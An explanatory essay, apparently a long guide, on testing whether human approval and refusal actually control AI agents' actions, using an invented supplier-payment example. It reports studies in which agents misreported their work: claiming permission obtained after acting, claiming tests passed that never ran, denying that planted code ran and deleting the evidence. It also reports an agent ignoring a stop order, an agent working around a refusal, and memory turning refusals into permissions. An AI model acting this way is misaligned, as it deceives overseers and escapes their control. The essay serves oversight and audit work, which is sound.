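The time between two clicks can understate how long an officer spent reviewing each invoice, because the officer may study twenty invoices first and then approve them all within a minute. It is fairer to compare the total time all the checks should take with the length of the officer's working day.

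A reviewer can estimate how likely a long run without rejections is to occur by chance. Suppose 1.5% of the payments that reach an officer should be rejected, the officer recognises all of them, and each payment is independent of the others. The chance of no rejections in a month of 200 payments is then 0.985^200, or about 5%. That is low enough to justify looking further, but among twenty such officers, a reviewer should expect about one to have such a month by chance.

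Reviewers should also match logged payments to the bank statement, to catch log entries for payments that never happened. *Skills as Verifiable Artifacts* (2026) proposes a test for agents in which every observed change must match a record of an approved and executed action, and every such record must match a change. The test also catches payments that skipped the approval gate or went to the wrong account. But it compares the operation and its target, not the time, so the payment in the invented example could pass despite its late approval.

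### Comparing the log with the permitted process

Conformance checking tests the order of steps. It comes from process mining, which reconstructs how an organisation works from the events its software records. *Conformance checking* (2020), a literature review, describes it as comparing recorded cases with a model of the process and analysing the deviations. A trace is all the events for one case, such as one payment.

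For the invented payment, the software would line up the permitted and recorded sequences so that as few steps as possible lack a partner.

| Sequence | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Extra step |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Permitted | Request | Notice | Approval | Release | |
| Recorded | Request | Notice | (missing) | Release | Approval |

It finds two deviations, a missing approval before the release and an unexpected one afterwards. It could equally match the missing approval to the later one and report that the release came too early.

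*WIENER STADTWERKE GmbH, Prüfung von SAP Beschaffungsprozessen* (2021) reports an audit by the Stadtrechnungshof Wien, Vienna's independent public audit office. The auditors used process mining to examine purchases by the parent company of Wiener Stadtwerke, the city's infrastructure group, where staff ordered and approved goods through ordinary business software. They split 1,511 orders from 2019 into 2,550 cases worth about €21 million. These cases took 1,050 different routes through the purchasing process, and about 80% of the routes occurred only once.

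| What the auditors looked for | How many they found | Explanation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Invoiced orders that nobody had released | About 17% | All were office supplies under €51, which were exempt |
| Orders entered after the invoice | About 7% of cases | Staff had bought something without following the order procedure |
| Orders above €20,000 without the required two-person approval | One | Somebody had configured the release permissions wrongly |

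*Case Study* (Handler and Preslmayr, 2023), the auditors' own account, describes a fault in the controls that the rarest deviation exposed. The software had recorded a two-stage release for the one large order, but one of the two people wasn't entitled to approve that amount. A check that only counted approvals would have missed this. The most common deviation was harmless.

Whether a conformance check flags a late order depends on the process model it uses. Wiener Stadtwerke's own process diagram included an instruction to enter the order afterwards if an invoice arrived without one, so a check against that diagram would have accepted the late orders. The Stadtrechnungshof flagged them because the group's guidelines required the order first, and it recommended sending such invoices back.

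*A Field Study on the Use of Process Mining of Event Logs* (Jans, Alles and Vasarhelyi, 2014) reports payments made without approval at a global bank. The bank's internal auditors had missed them in the same data using conventional methods. Process mining made it possible to examine every case, whereas a random sample of 100 would have had about a 4% chance of including the one faulty large order.

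The Vienna auditors still couldn't give a definite percentage of cases that followed the intended process. Some steps, such as checking delivered goods, left no separate record in the software, and the process was too complex to analyse without simplifying it. They also depended on the company's internal audit department to extract the data.

### Who writes the log and who can change it

In *Internal Auditing and Process Mining*, Jans, Alles and Vasarhelyi value event logs as evidence because software records them automatically and independently of the person under audit. That independence is lost if an agent, or the software that runs it, writes the only log of what the agent did.

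Many organisations offer tamper-evident logs as a safeguard. *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System* (2026) notes that engineers used these logs long before AI agents. In one type, the hash chain, each entry includes a hash of the previous one. If someone changes the approval time in line 8 from 14:09:40 to 14:04:40, the hash of line 8 changes and no longer matches the copy in line 9. An administrator who controls the whole log could recalculate every later hash, so an outside party should regularly receive and keep the latest hash.

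A hash chain protects a log entry from later changes, but it can't ensure that the entry was true when it was written. Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Hearsay*, tested this with a coding agent's harness, the software that runs the agent and writes its log. They made the harness leave a model reply out of the log in 14 runs and add an invented sentence in another 14. The harness's hash chain passed verification in all 28 runs, but a separate log of the traffic between the harness and the model exposed every false record.

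Careful reading didn't make up for the lack of a separate log. When Dai and colleagues made small changes to 115 records, the most reliable model reader flagged 49% of the altered records and 5% of the clean ones. Human readers, deciding by majority vote, flagged 37% of the altered records and 10% of the clean ones. In a later test with rules fixed in advance, an automatic comparison with the separate log found 64 of 66 alterations and wrongly flagged none of the 84 clean records. But in an earlier test, it wrongly flagged 37 of 115 clean records under the exemptions the researchers had named beforehand. The experiments covered coding tasks of at most seven minutes, so the exact rates may not carry over to a finance department.

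None of the 16 agent frameworks that Dai and colleagues examined kept a record that an outsider could check without trusting the framework. Records also had gaps when no one had tampered with them. In 19 of 28 runs, the widely used harness SWE-agent left out tool calls that the model had made, and the saved records looked complete.

The company has one independent record of its payments, the bank statement, which the agent and the finance team can't edit. But the bank has no record of whether the officer approved anything. The company therefore needs a second independent record of approvals. For example, a sign-in service run by another team could log each approval with the amount and account number. That log would not be independent if the administrator of the payment system could edit it.

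When several agents or organisations take part, someone has to keep their records consistent with each other. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) assigns this to whoever operates the layer that coordinates the agents. This is practical, but it gives one party considerable control over the evidence, so the others should keep their own copies.

### The agent's report of its own approval

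In line 10 of the invented log, the agent reports "approval obtained, invoice paid". Both statements are true, but their order wrongly suggests that approval came before payment. *The Agent Knew* (2026) contains a similar test case, in which an agent stopped a group of computers, received permission afterwards, and reported that it had "requested and obtained permission". The same study includes a report in which an agent disclosed that it had worked around a refusal.

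Other reports describe things that never happened. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) compared agents' reports with their session logs and found one in which the agent wrote "All tests pass" although it hadn't run any tests.

The state of the system afterwards can mislead too. In 62 trials in *Characterizing LLM Agent Behaviors in Module Shadowing Environments* (2026), agents ran code that researchers had planted, but they mentioned the security problem in only 13 of their final reports. In some of those 13, they falsely denied that the code had run. In two cases, the agent deleted or overwrote the file that would have shown that the code ran. Independent file logs still contained the evidence.

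A false report of approval can also affect later decisions if the agent stores it in its memory. *Agent Memory Is a Surface for Endogenous Authorization Laundering* (2026) tested this by adding agents' own log lines to their task history. The model that maintained the memory then created 171 records of permission that cited only those lines, compared with 4 in a control group. In nearly all the errors that came from the added lines, the model treated a refusal, an order or a request to escalate as permission. A reviewer who finds "supplier pre-approved" in an agent's memory should therefore trace it to a decision a person made in another system.

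### What a missing record permits

*Auditable Claims* allows three verdicts on a claim: supported, contradicted and undecidable. In its teaching example, two emails lack a recorded permission. For the first, the authorisation server's log is complete and contains no permission, which contradicts the claim that a person approved every such email. For the second, the company lost the log for that hour while moving it to new storage. The permission may never have existed or may have disappeared with the log, so the verdict is undecidable.

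The same distinction applies to the finance officer. Suppose the company has lost the approval page's log for the afternoon of the payment, and the bank statement shows that the money left at 14:05:02. The reviewer can conclude that the company hasn't shown that the officer could refuse, but not that the officer couldn't, because the officer may have had the request open since 13:52 with a working Reject button.

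A reviewer could easily mistake a lost log entry for a missing approval. Suppose that 2 of 200 payments went out without approval, and that the log loses 1% of its entries at random. The log will then lack an approval for those two payments and, on average, for about two of the 198 approved ones. A payment with no approval in the log is therefore about as likely to have been approved as not.

A missing approval is strong evidence only if the log is otherwise complete. The reviewer can check for gaps in the sequence numbers, or see whether the log contains the approvals for other payments that afternoon. If every approval before and after the missing one is there and no number is skipped, a lost record is an unlikely explanation.

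Under this rule, a company that loses its logs avoids a finding of violation that complete logs might have supported, but it also loses the right to claim that its officers can refuse payments. *Auditable Claims* recommends reporting the lost logs as a separate failure. A buyer or regulator can reasonably decline to rely on a safeguard that the company can't demonstrate. The Amsterdam court treated Uber's unproven human review similarly.

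The Stadtrechnungshof found that for some invoices from related companies, the software had recorded only automatic entries where a responsible person should have approved payment. The auditors reported that they couldn't trace whether anyone had checked these invoices, but they didn't claim that nobody had.

Supporting a claim also takes more evidence than contradicting it. One payment released before the officer's approval contradicts the claim that the officer could refuse every payment in November. To support the claim, the company needs evidence for each payment and evidence that the list is complete. Even a complete set of records can't show what the officer understood when clicking Approve.

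### Working from public sources alone

Journalists and outside researchers usually have no access to internal logs. LUMINA-30's *Public-Source Review Template* asks them to list what each public source supports and what it doesn't prove, and to distinguish facts, inferences and unknowns. They should also identify the last point when a person could plausibly have refused, then look separately for evidence that this point existed and that a refusal there would have worked.

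Amazon publicly blamed the Kiro outage on misconfigured access controls. It is a reasonable inference, but not a confirmed fact, that no colleague had a chance to refuse. It is unknown whether Kiro requested the engineer's permission, and finding out would require the session log and the settings in force at the time.

Public sources can be much stronger evidence when they draw on internal records. The SEC investigated Knight Capital, so its order gives the number of warning emails and the time they began. A press statement that "a person approves every payment" shows only what the company promised.

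Outsiders can more easily disprove a promise that an agent will always obey a stop message than confirm it. Yue's screenshot of her OpenClaw agent, if genuine, is enough to disprove it for that agent, because it shows the agent kept issuing commands after she had told it to stop. Screenshots of agents that did stop could not prove such a promise, however many there were.

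## Testing whether a rejection stops the action

If the finance officer approved every payment last year, the company has no past rejection to show that a refusal stops a payment. Someone then has to test this by rejecting a payment under conditions where it would do no harm if the payment went through anyway.

### Why the logs may contain no refusals

Most invoices are fine, so an officer can go months without a reason to reject one. Reviewers may also reject less as they get used to an agent. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) examined people who review code written by AI agents. Among reviewers whose approval rate changed by at least five percentage points, the rate rose for 65%.

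An old rejection may be of little use even if the workflow hasn't changed since, for example if it concerned a €300 invoice that took a different route.

*Design and Cross-Domain Evaluation of an Agent Execution Harness* (2026) warns that an AI reviewer that has only approved good drafts is untested, so developers should give it a bad draft and watch what it does. A Reject button needs the same kind of test, because if nobody has ever clicked it on a large payment, the code behind it may never have run.

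### The paired-decision test

A paired-decision test runs the same case twice, once with Approve and once with Reject, and compares the actual effects. Deng and colleagues used this method to audit agents. For the €48,000 payment, it would work like this:

1. Write down the claim and the pass mark. Owotogbe, Nasiri and colleagues (2026), in *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing*, recommend specifying the system, the acceptable behaviour, the conditions and the criterion for passing. Here the claim might be that if the officer rejects a supplier payment above €10,000, no instruction to pay it reaches the bank within seven days. The claim needs a time limit because a nightly job could still send the payment hours later.
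2. Fix the case. The tester saves a copy of the invoice, the supplier's record, the account balance, the permissions, the workflow version and the agent's proposed payment. Both runs start from this copy. If the agent wrote a new proposal each time, it might ask for a different amount, and the tester couldn't tell whether the decision or the proposal caused a difference.
3. Intercept the real effect. A stand-in for the bank accepts payment instructions and records them without moving money. It should replace only the bank, because replacing the payment system as well would remove one of the parts under test.
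4. Approve the payment, and check that the instruction reaches the stand-in.
5. Restore the saved copy, and reject the payment. Everything else stays the same, and the tester waits until the seven days have passed, or moves the test system's clock forward.
6. Compare what the stand-in received in the two runs. The agent's final message and the invoice's status don't count as evidence, since either can be wrong.

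If an officer rejects a payment to a supplier, the system can still email the supplier about the rejection without failing the test, because the rejection was meant to stop only the payment. But the system fails if it sends the money, even if it then recalls it. Deng and colleagues also count effects that the system later reverses.

| Approve run | Reject run | Conclusion |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Paid | Not paid | The decision controlled the payment in this case |
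| Paid | Paid | The rejection had no effect |
| Not paid | Not paid | The test can't tell, because the payment may not have been able to go out at all |
| Not paid | Paid | The workflow reads the answers the wrong way round |

A pass covers only the case the tester ran. The company needs a separate pair of tests for the urgent-supplier branch, for example, and another pair for when the officer approves and then withdraws the approval.

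The test copy may also differ from the live system. If the live agent has a bank login that the copy lacks, the test will miss a payment made with that login. In *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services*, a working draft on how banks could document their agents, Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues (2026) ask testers to state how closely the test matched the real deployment, including its tools and access permissions.

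### Stopping what the officer refuses, finishing what the officer approves

Deng and colleagues include the Approve run in a test of refusal because they hold a system to two obligations. The first, refusal safety, means that no effect the person has refused occurs after the decision. The second, bounded authorization completeness, means that every approved action happens within a set limit if it is still possible and its conditions still hold.

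A system that does nothing meets the first obligation perfectly. Deng and colleagues calculated that, in 100 of their cases, a program that never acts would prevent all 100 refused effects but complete none of the 100 approved actions. A program that always acts would complete all the approved actions but also cause all the refused effects. If the company's connection to the bank were down, the payment system would get a perfect score on a test that used only Reject.

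Lost approvals can also weaken refusal indirectly. If approved payments keep disappearing, someone may add a branch that skips the officer so that suppliers get paid on time.

The two obligations can apply to the same request. Suppose the officer approves €40,000 of the invoice and refuses an €8,000 item. The payment system then has to pay the first amount and hold back the second. Deng and colleagues keep track of such cases with a list of what the system still owes:

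work still owed = actions the latest decision authorises − actions already completed

The word "latest" matters because withdrawn approvals must come off this list. The system is sometimes right to ask again, for instance if the price has changed since the officer approved the action. Deng and colleagues count an action as unfinished when the system asks again, but distinguish it from one that the system failed to carry out by oversight.

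### What happened after Approve and Reject

Deng and colleagues tested three layers. The model chooses which action to request, the framework (the software that runs the agent) pauses and resumes the work, and the workflow sends the decision to the step that causes the effect.

| Layer | Test | After a refusal | After an approval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Models | 100 retail cases with each of three models | 0 of 300 refused effects executed | 293 of 300 actions completed |
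| Framework: CrewAI | Resuming after a pause | 0 of 672 refused effects executed | 336 of 672 actions completed |
| Framework: Google ADK | Two approvals in one combined reply | Not part of this comparison | One of the two actions lost in all 9 runs |
| Framework: Agno | Transfers whose approval had lapsed or that the user had withdrawn | All withdrawn transfers executed | All lapsed transfers executed |
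| Workflows: n8n | 59 public workflows | 4 of 59 refused effects executed | All 59 effects executed |

#### The models

GPT-6.1-Sol, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Claude Haiku 5.5 each worked in a simulated shop, where they could cancel orders, change addresses and exchange goods. No other software blocked rejected requests, so the zero in the first row depended on the models alone. Another 72 pairs added pressure, such as urgent shipping or an earlier, broader yes still in the conversation. In these pairs too, the models carried out no refused action and completed every approved one.

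GPT-6.1-Sol accounted for four of the seven unfinished approvals and Claude Haiku 5.5 for three. In one case, GPT-6.1-Sol cancelled one order and then asked again about a second that the customer had already approved. In another, it found a price difference and asked for confirmation, as a careful shop assistant might have done. In a larger set of 3,300 approvals, the three models left 68 unfinished, or about 2%.

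Restating exactly which action the customer had approved seemed to help GPT-6.1-Sol, which completed the task in all 150 runs, up from 142. But those runs covered only 30 tasks, so the difference could be chance. Claude Haiku 5.5 showed no such gain.

#### The frameworks

CrewAI saved every approval, and the business records were intact. But after a pause in a workflow with parallel or branching steps, CrewAI did not reschedule the approved step, so the work didn't happen. When the researchers repaired a copy of CrewAI's code, all 672 approved actions ran.

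When a user approved two cancellations in Google's ADK, ADK carried out only one if both approvals came back in the same reply. It carried out both when the approvals came back in separate replies. OpenAI's agent toolkit and LangGraph lost no approvals in similar replays.

CrewAI and ADK failed by doing too little, while Agno made transfers it no longer had permission to make. With each of the three models, Agno executed all four transfers whose reserve condition had lapsed and all four for which the user had withdrawn approval. Testing only whether the model obeys a rejection would have missed this, because Agno stored the old approval separately from the conversation in which the user withdrew it.

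#### The public workflows

From an archive of 5,606 public n8n workflows, the researchers selected 100 whose approval steps they could interpret. They excluded 33 that didn't run to the end, two that didn't perform the action even after Approve, and six that weren't comparable for policy reasons. Of the remaining 59, four performed the action after Reject.

All four had passed a check for an approval step. One wrote "Approved" after a rejection, and changing only that word to "Pending" made Reject work.

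#### Finding the fault

A failed pair doesn't show where the fault is. To find it, Deng and colleagues compare the person's decision with the requests the model generated, the requests the framework sent on and the effects that followed, and look for the first mismatch. If the officer approved a payment that the model never requested, the fault is probably in the model or its instructions. If the model requested it but the framework never sent it, the framework lost the request. If the payment went out after a rejection, some code didn't check the officer's answer.

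### What these results can't estimate

These figures don't estimate how often rejections fail in real companies. Deng and colleagues chose the retail cases because they looked risky, and the n8n workflows because their approval paths were easy to interpret. Four in 59 is 6.8%, with a 95% interval of 2.7% to 16.2%, but that interval reflects chance variation among similar workflows and doesn't account for how the researchers picked them. A public template also may not be in use anywhere.

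CrewAI's 50% is even less like a general failure rate. The fault depended on a particular workflow structure, so the figure probably reflects how many of the tests had that structure. A company could lose anywhere from none to all of its approvals after a pause, depending on how many of its workflows have it.

The CrewAI tests reused 42 proposals involving 20 customers, so the 672 runs contain far less information than 672 unrelated cases would. Because a script made the decisions, the study did not test whether a person would have noticed that an action was wrong.

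The study does establish that these faults exist and that others can reproduce them. That is reason enough for a company using the same version of Agno to run its own pair of tests.

### Why zero failures in 100 trials is not a zero rate

Each model executed none of its 100 refused effects, but a model that disregarded 1% of rejections would still get through 100 independent trials without a failure 37% of the time (0.99^100). For a run of n trials with no failures, the upper end of the study's 95% interval is:

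upper limit = 3.84 ÷ (n + 3.84)

The 3.84 is the square of 1.96, the usual multiplier for a 95% interval. With 100 trials, the limit is 3.84 ÷ 103.84, or 3.7%. Lowering it to 1% takes at least 3.84 × 99 trials, which rounds up to 381.

| Trials without a failure | True rate could be as high as |
| --- | --- |
| 20 | 16.1% |
| 100 | 3.7% |
| 381 | 1.0% |
| 3,838 | 0.1% |

Whether a 1% failure rate is acceptable depends on how often people refuse. If the officer rejects three payments a month, or 36 a year, there is a 30% chance that at least one of them goes out anyway. For payments of €48,000, the company would probably want a lower rate.

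The formula assumes independent trials. Suppose a tester runs 20 invoices 20 times each and sees no failures in 400 runs. If the result depends entirely on the invoice, the repeats add no information, and the limit is still the 16.1% for 20 trials. Testing many different invoices is better than repeating a few.

Running many trials helps when testing a language model, which can respond differently to the same case, but it helps much less with ordinary code. A branch that ignores the officer's answer will usually ignore it every time, so testing one pair on that branch would reveal the fault, even if 381 pairs on another branch had missed it. If a component outside the model checks the decision just before payment, the company can concentrate on testing every route to that component.

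### Testing the people

A paired-decision test shows that a rejection would stop the payment, but not that the officer would reject it, or do so in time. Three kinds of exercise can test whether the officer would.

| Exercise | What it measures | Main cost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Seeded case | Whether the officer refuses a request that deserves refusal | The officer's time, and some trust |
| Unannounced stop drill | How long it takes from the alert until the agent has stopped | Interrupted work |
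| Absent-approver drill | What the system does when nobody answers | A delay, if the payment is genuine |

#### Seeded cases

A seeded case is a deliberately wrong request that a tester puts among the real ones. For the finance officer, it could be an invoice whose account number doesn't match the supplier's file. The tester writes down the right answer beforehand and makes sure the payment can't go out even if the officer approves it. Hsu and colleagues recommend such tests for any agent that relies on human approval.

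The method is useful because the right answer is known. According to *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025), it is hard to prove that people relied too much on a system, partly because many oversight decisions have no known right outcome.

Other industries already use planted cases to test their staff. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), a report from Apollo Research, which tests AI models, gives two American examples. Airport security staff see fictitious weapons projected onto their X-ray screens, and clinical laboratories have to process samples with known results alongside those of real patients. Apollo has planted failures to test the AI monitors at Anthropic and OpenAI, but Pistillo and colleagues found no published test of this kind for the people who review what those monitors flag.

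Seeding an approval page with requests that should be denied can show how well the page helps people catch them. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) asked 80 volunteers to approve or deny an agent's actions. Each volunteer saw 12 requests, half of which broke the user's instructions. Volunteers approved 66 of 120 bad requests when a conventional prompt described only the next step. They approved 29 of 120 when the page quoted the user's original instruction and stated what the action would do given the earlier steps.

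Most of that improvement came from having more information. A plain log with the same facts in chronological order brought the number down to 39, and the gap between 39 and 29 could be due to chance. If an officer misses many seeded invoices, the company should check what the approval page displays before blaming the officer.

Hossain and colleagues also counted how many legitimate requests people approved. The number fell from 110 of 120 with the conventional prompt to 103 with the best page. Like the Approve run, this count matters because an officer who rejected everything would catch every seeded invoice.

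Such tests are likely to overstate how well reviewers catch bad requests. Half of the requests in the experiment were bad, and people miss a larger share of bad requests when they are as rare as they are for the officer. Pistillo and colleagues add that reviewers behave differently when they suspect a test.

Seeding more invoices would give a result sooner but would make bad invoices less rare. At two a month, the company needs ten months to collect 20 results. If the officer catches 16 of the 20, the rate is 80%, with a 95% interval of roughly 58% to 92%. Twenty results are enough to distinguish a careful officer from one who approves everything, but not to compare two careful officers.

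The exercise takes the officer about eight minutes a month, at four minutes per invoice. Loss of trust may be a bigger problem than the time if staff feel that the company is trying to catch them out. Telling them in advance that there will be seeded invoices, but not when, reduces this problem, though it also makes them more suspicious of every invoice.

#### Unannounced stop drills

In a stop drill, the tester triggers an alert about a running agent without telling the people on duty that it is an exercise. For agents that work alone and hand over to a person when needed, Hsu and colleagues propose measuring how long the person takes to acknowledge the handover request and how long they take to be competently in control, and recording what the agent does in the meantime.

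A drill that times only how long a person takes to acknowledge an alert can badly understate how long the agent keeps running. Pistillo and colleagues cite an incident that OpenAI disclosed, in which a monitor flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but the run did not end until 2.5 hours after that. A drill that stopped timing when the person opened the alert would have recorded three minutes.

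For the payment agent, the tester should keep timing until the stand-in bank stops receiving instructions. The tester should also check payments already in the queue, since they may still go out that evening after the agent has stopped. A drill on a test copy takes little more than staff time, but it may miss problems such as an expired password. A drill on the live agent can find those problems, but it interrupts real work and may leave invoices half processed.

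One successful stop doesn't show that the team could cope with many alerts at once. According to Pistillo and colleagues, people at Anthropic review about 50 agent records a week from those its monitors flag. At that pace, reviewing 5,000 flags from one incident would take 100 weeks. Staff would presumably work faster in an emergency, and a drill with twenty simultaneous alerts would give the company some idea of how much faster.

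#### Absent-approver drills

In an absent-approver drill, the tester submits the €48,000 payment to the test system while the officer is away, and nobody answers. The test has to run past every time limit in the chain, including the finance director's if the request escalates. In a second run, both the officer and the finance director should be unavailable, because the last fallback in the chain determines whether the payment goes through when nobody answers.

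At the end of the drill, the money should still be in the account, and somebody should know that a request is waiting. If the payment system holds the money but tells nobody, the supplier goes unpaid. The drill takes almost no staff time, so a company has little excuse for skipping it.

### Checklists and experiments

Regulators face the same problem on a larger scale. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) discusses how to check whether an organisation meets the EU AI Act's requirement for effective human oversight. The methods it describes range from checklists to experiments.

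An auditor might check whether there is a stop button and whether the overseer has been trained. This takes little effort and is easy to repeat, but an organisation can pass even if its overseers catch nothing. The four n8n workflows are a small example, since each would have passed a check for an approval step.

In an experiment, overseers work with the system for a set time while researchers record whether they notice its errors and override them correctly. This tests what the law requires, but it takes money and people trained in such studies, which small companies may not have. Langer and colleagues also doubt that results from one setting apply to another, since an overseer who watches a vehicle for hours needs different skills from one who assesses loan applications. It is also unclear how often to repeat the experiment, for example whether to do so after a software update or a change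 of staff.

Some requirements also have no agreed right answer. Fairness, for example, has several definitions that a system can't satisfy all at once, so a tester can't simply count how many unfair decisions an overseer caught. Langer and colleagues warn that without concrete standards, an organisation could justify almost any arrangement afterwards as the best possible.

One suggestion is to combine the two approaches, using an experiment where the checklist gives no clear result. For refusals, I'd draw the line differently. Whether money left the account after a Reject is a matter of fact that a company can test automatically at low cost, so there is no good reason to settle for a checklist there. The officer's judgment is harder to test. Seeded invoices can test it on errors with a known answer, such as a wrong account number, but they can't show how the officer would handle a payment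 that two honest colleagues would disagree about.

### A test plan for the supplier payment

The company could begin with this plan for payments above €10,000.

| Test | How much | Pass mark |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Paired decisions on every route to the bank, including urgent and new suppliers | One pair per route | One instruction after Approve, none after Reject |
| Approval, then withdrawal before the bank run | Once per route | No instruction |
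| Rejections that only the agent enforces | 381 different invoices | No instruction |
| Nobody answers | Once with the officer away, once with the director away too | Money still in the account, and someone knows about the request |
| Stop drill | Twice a year | No instruction after the time limit that the company set beforehand |
| Seeded invoices | Two a month, scored together with wrongly refused genuine ones | A catch rate that the company set beforehand |

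The third test is necessary only if nothing outside the model checks the officer's answer. In that case, adding such a check would be a better use of the company's time than running 381 trials.

Someone outside the finance team should run the plan and keep the stand-in bank's records. If a single rejected payment reaches the stand-in, the company should stop using that route until it fixes the fault, even if the average result is good.

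The results apply only to the system the company tested. Hsu and colleagues propose attaching to every assessment a list of the changes that would void it, such as a new model, a new type of action or the removal of an important control. The company can automate the first two tests and run them after every such change, before the new version handles a real invoice. It should repeat the seeded invoices when a new officer takes over, because the earlier results apply only to the previous officer.
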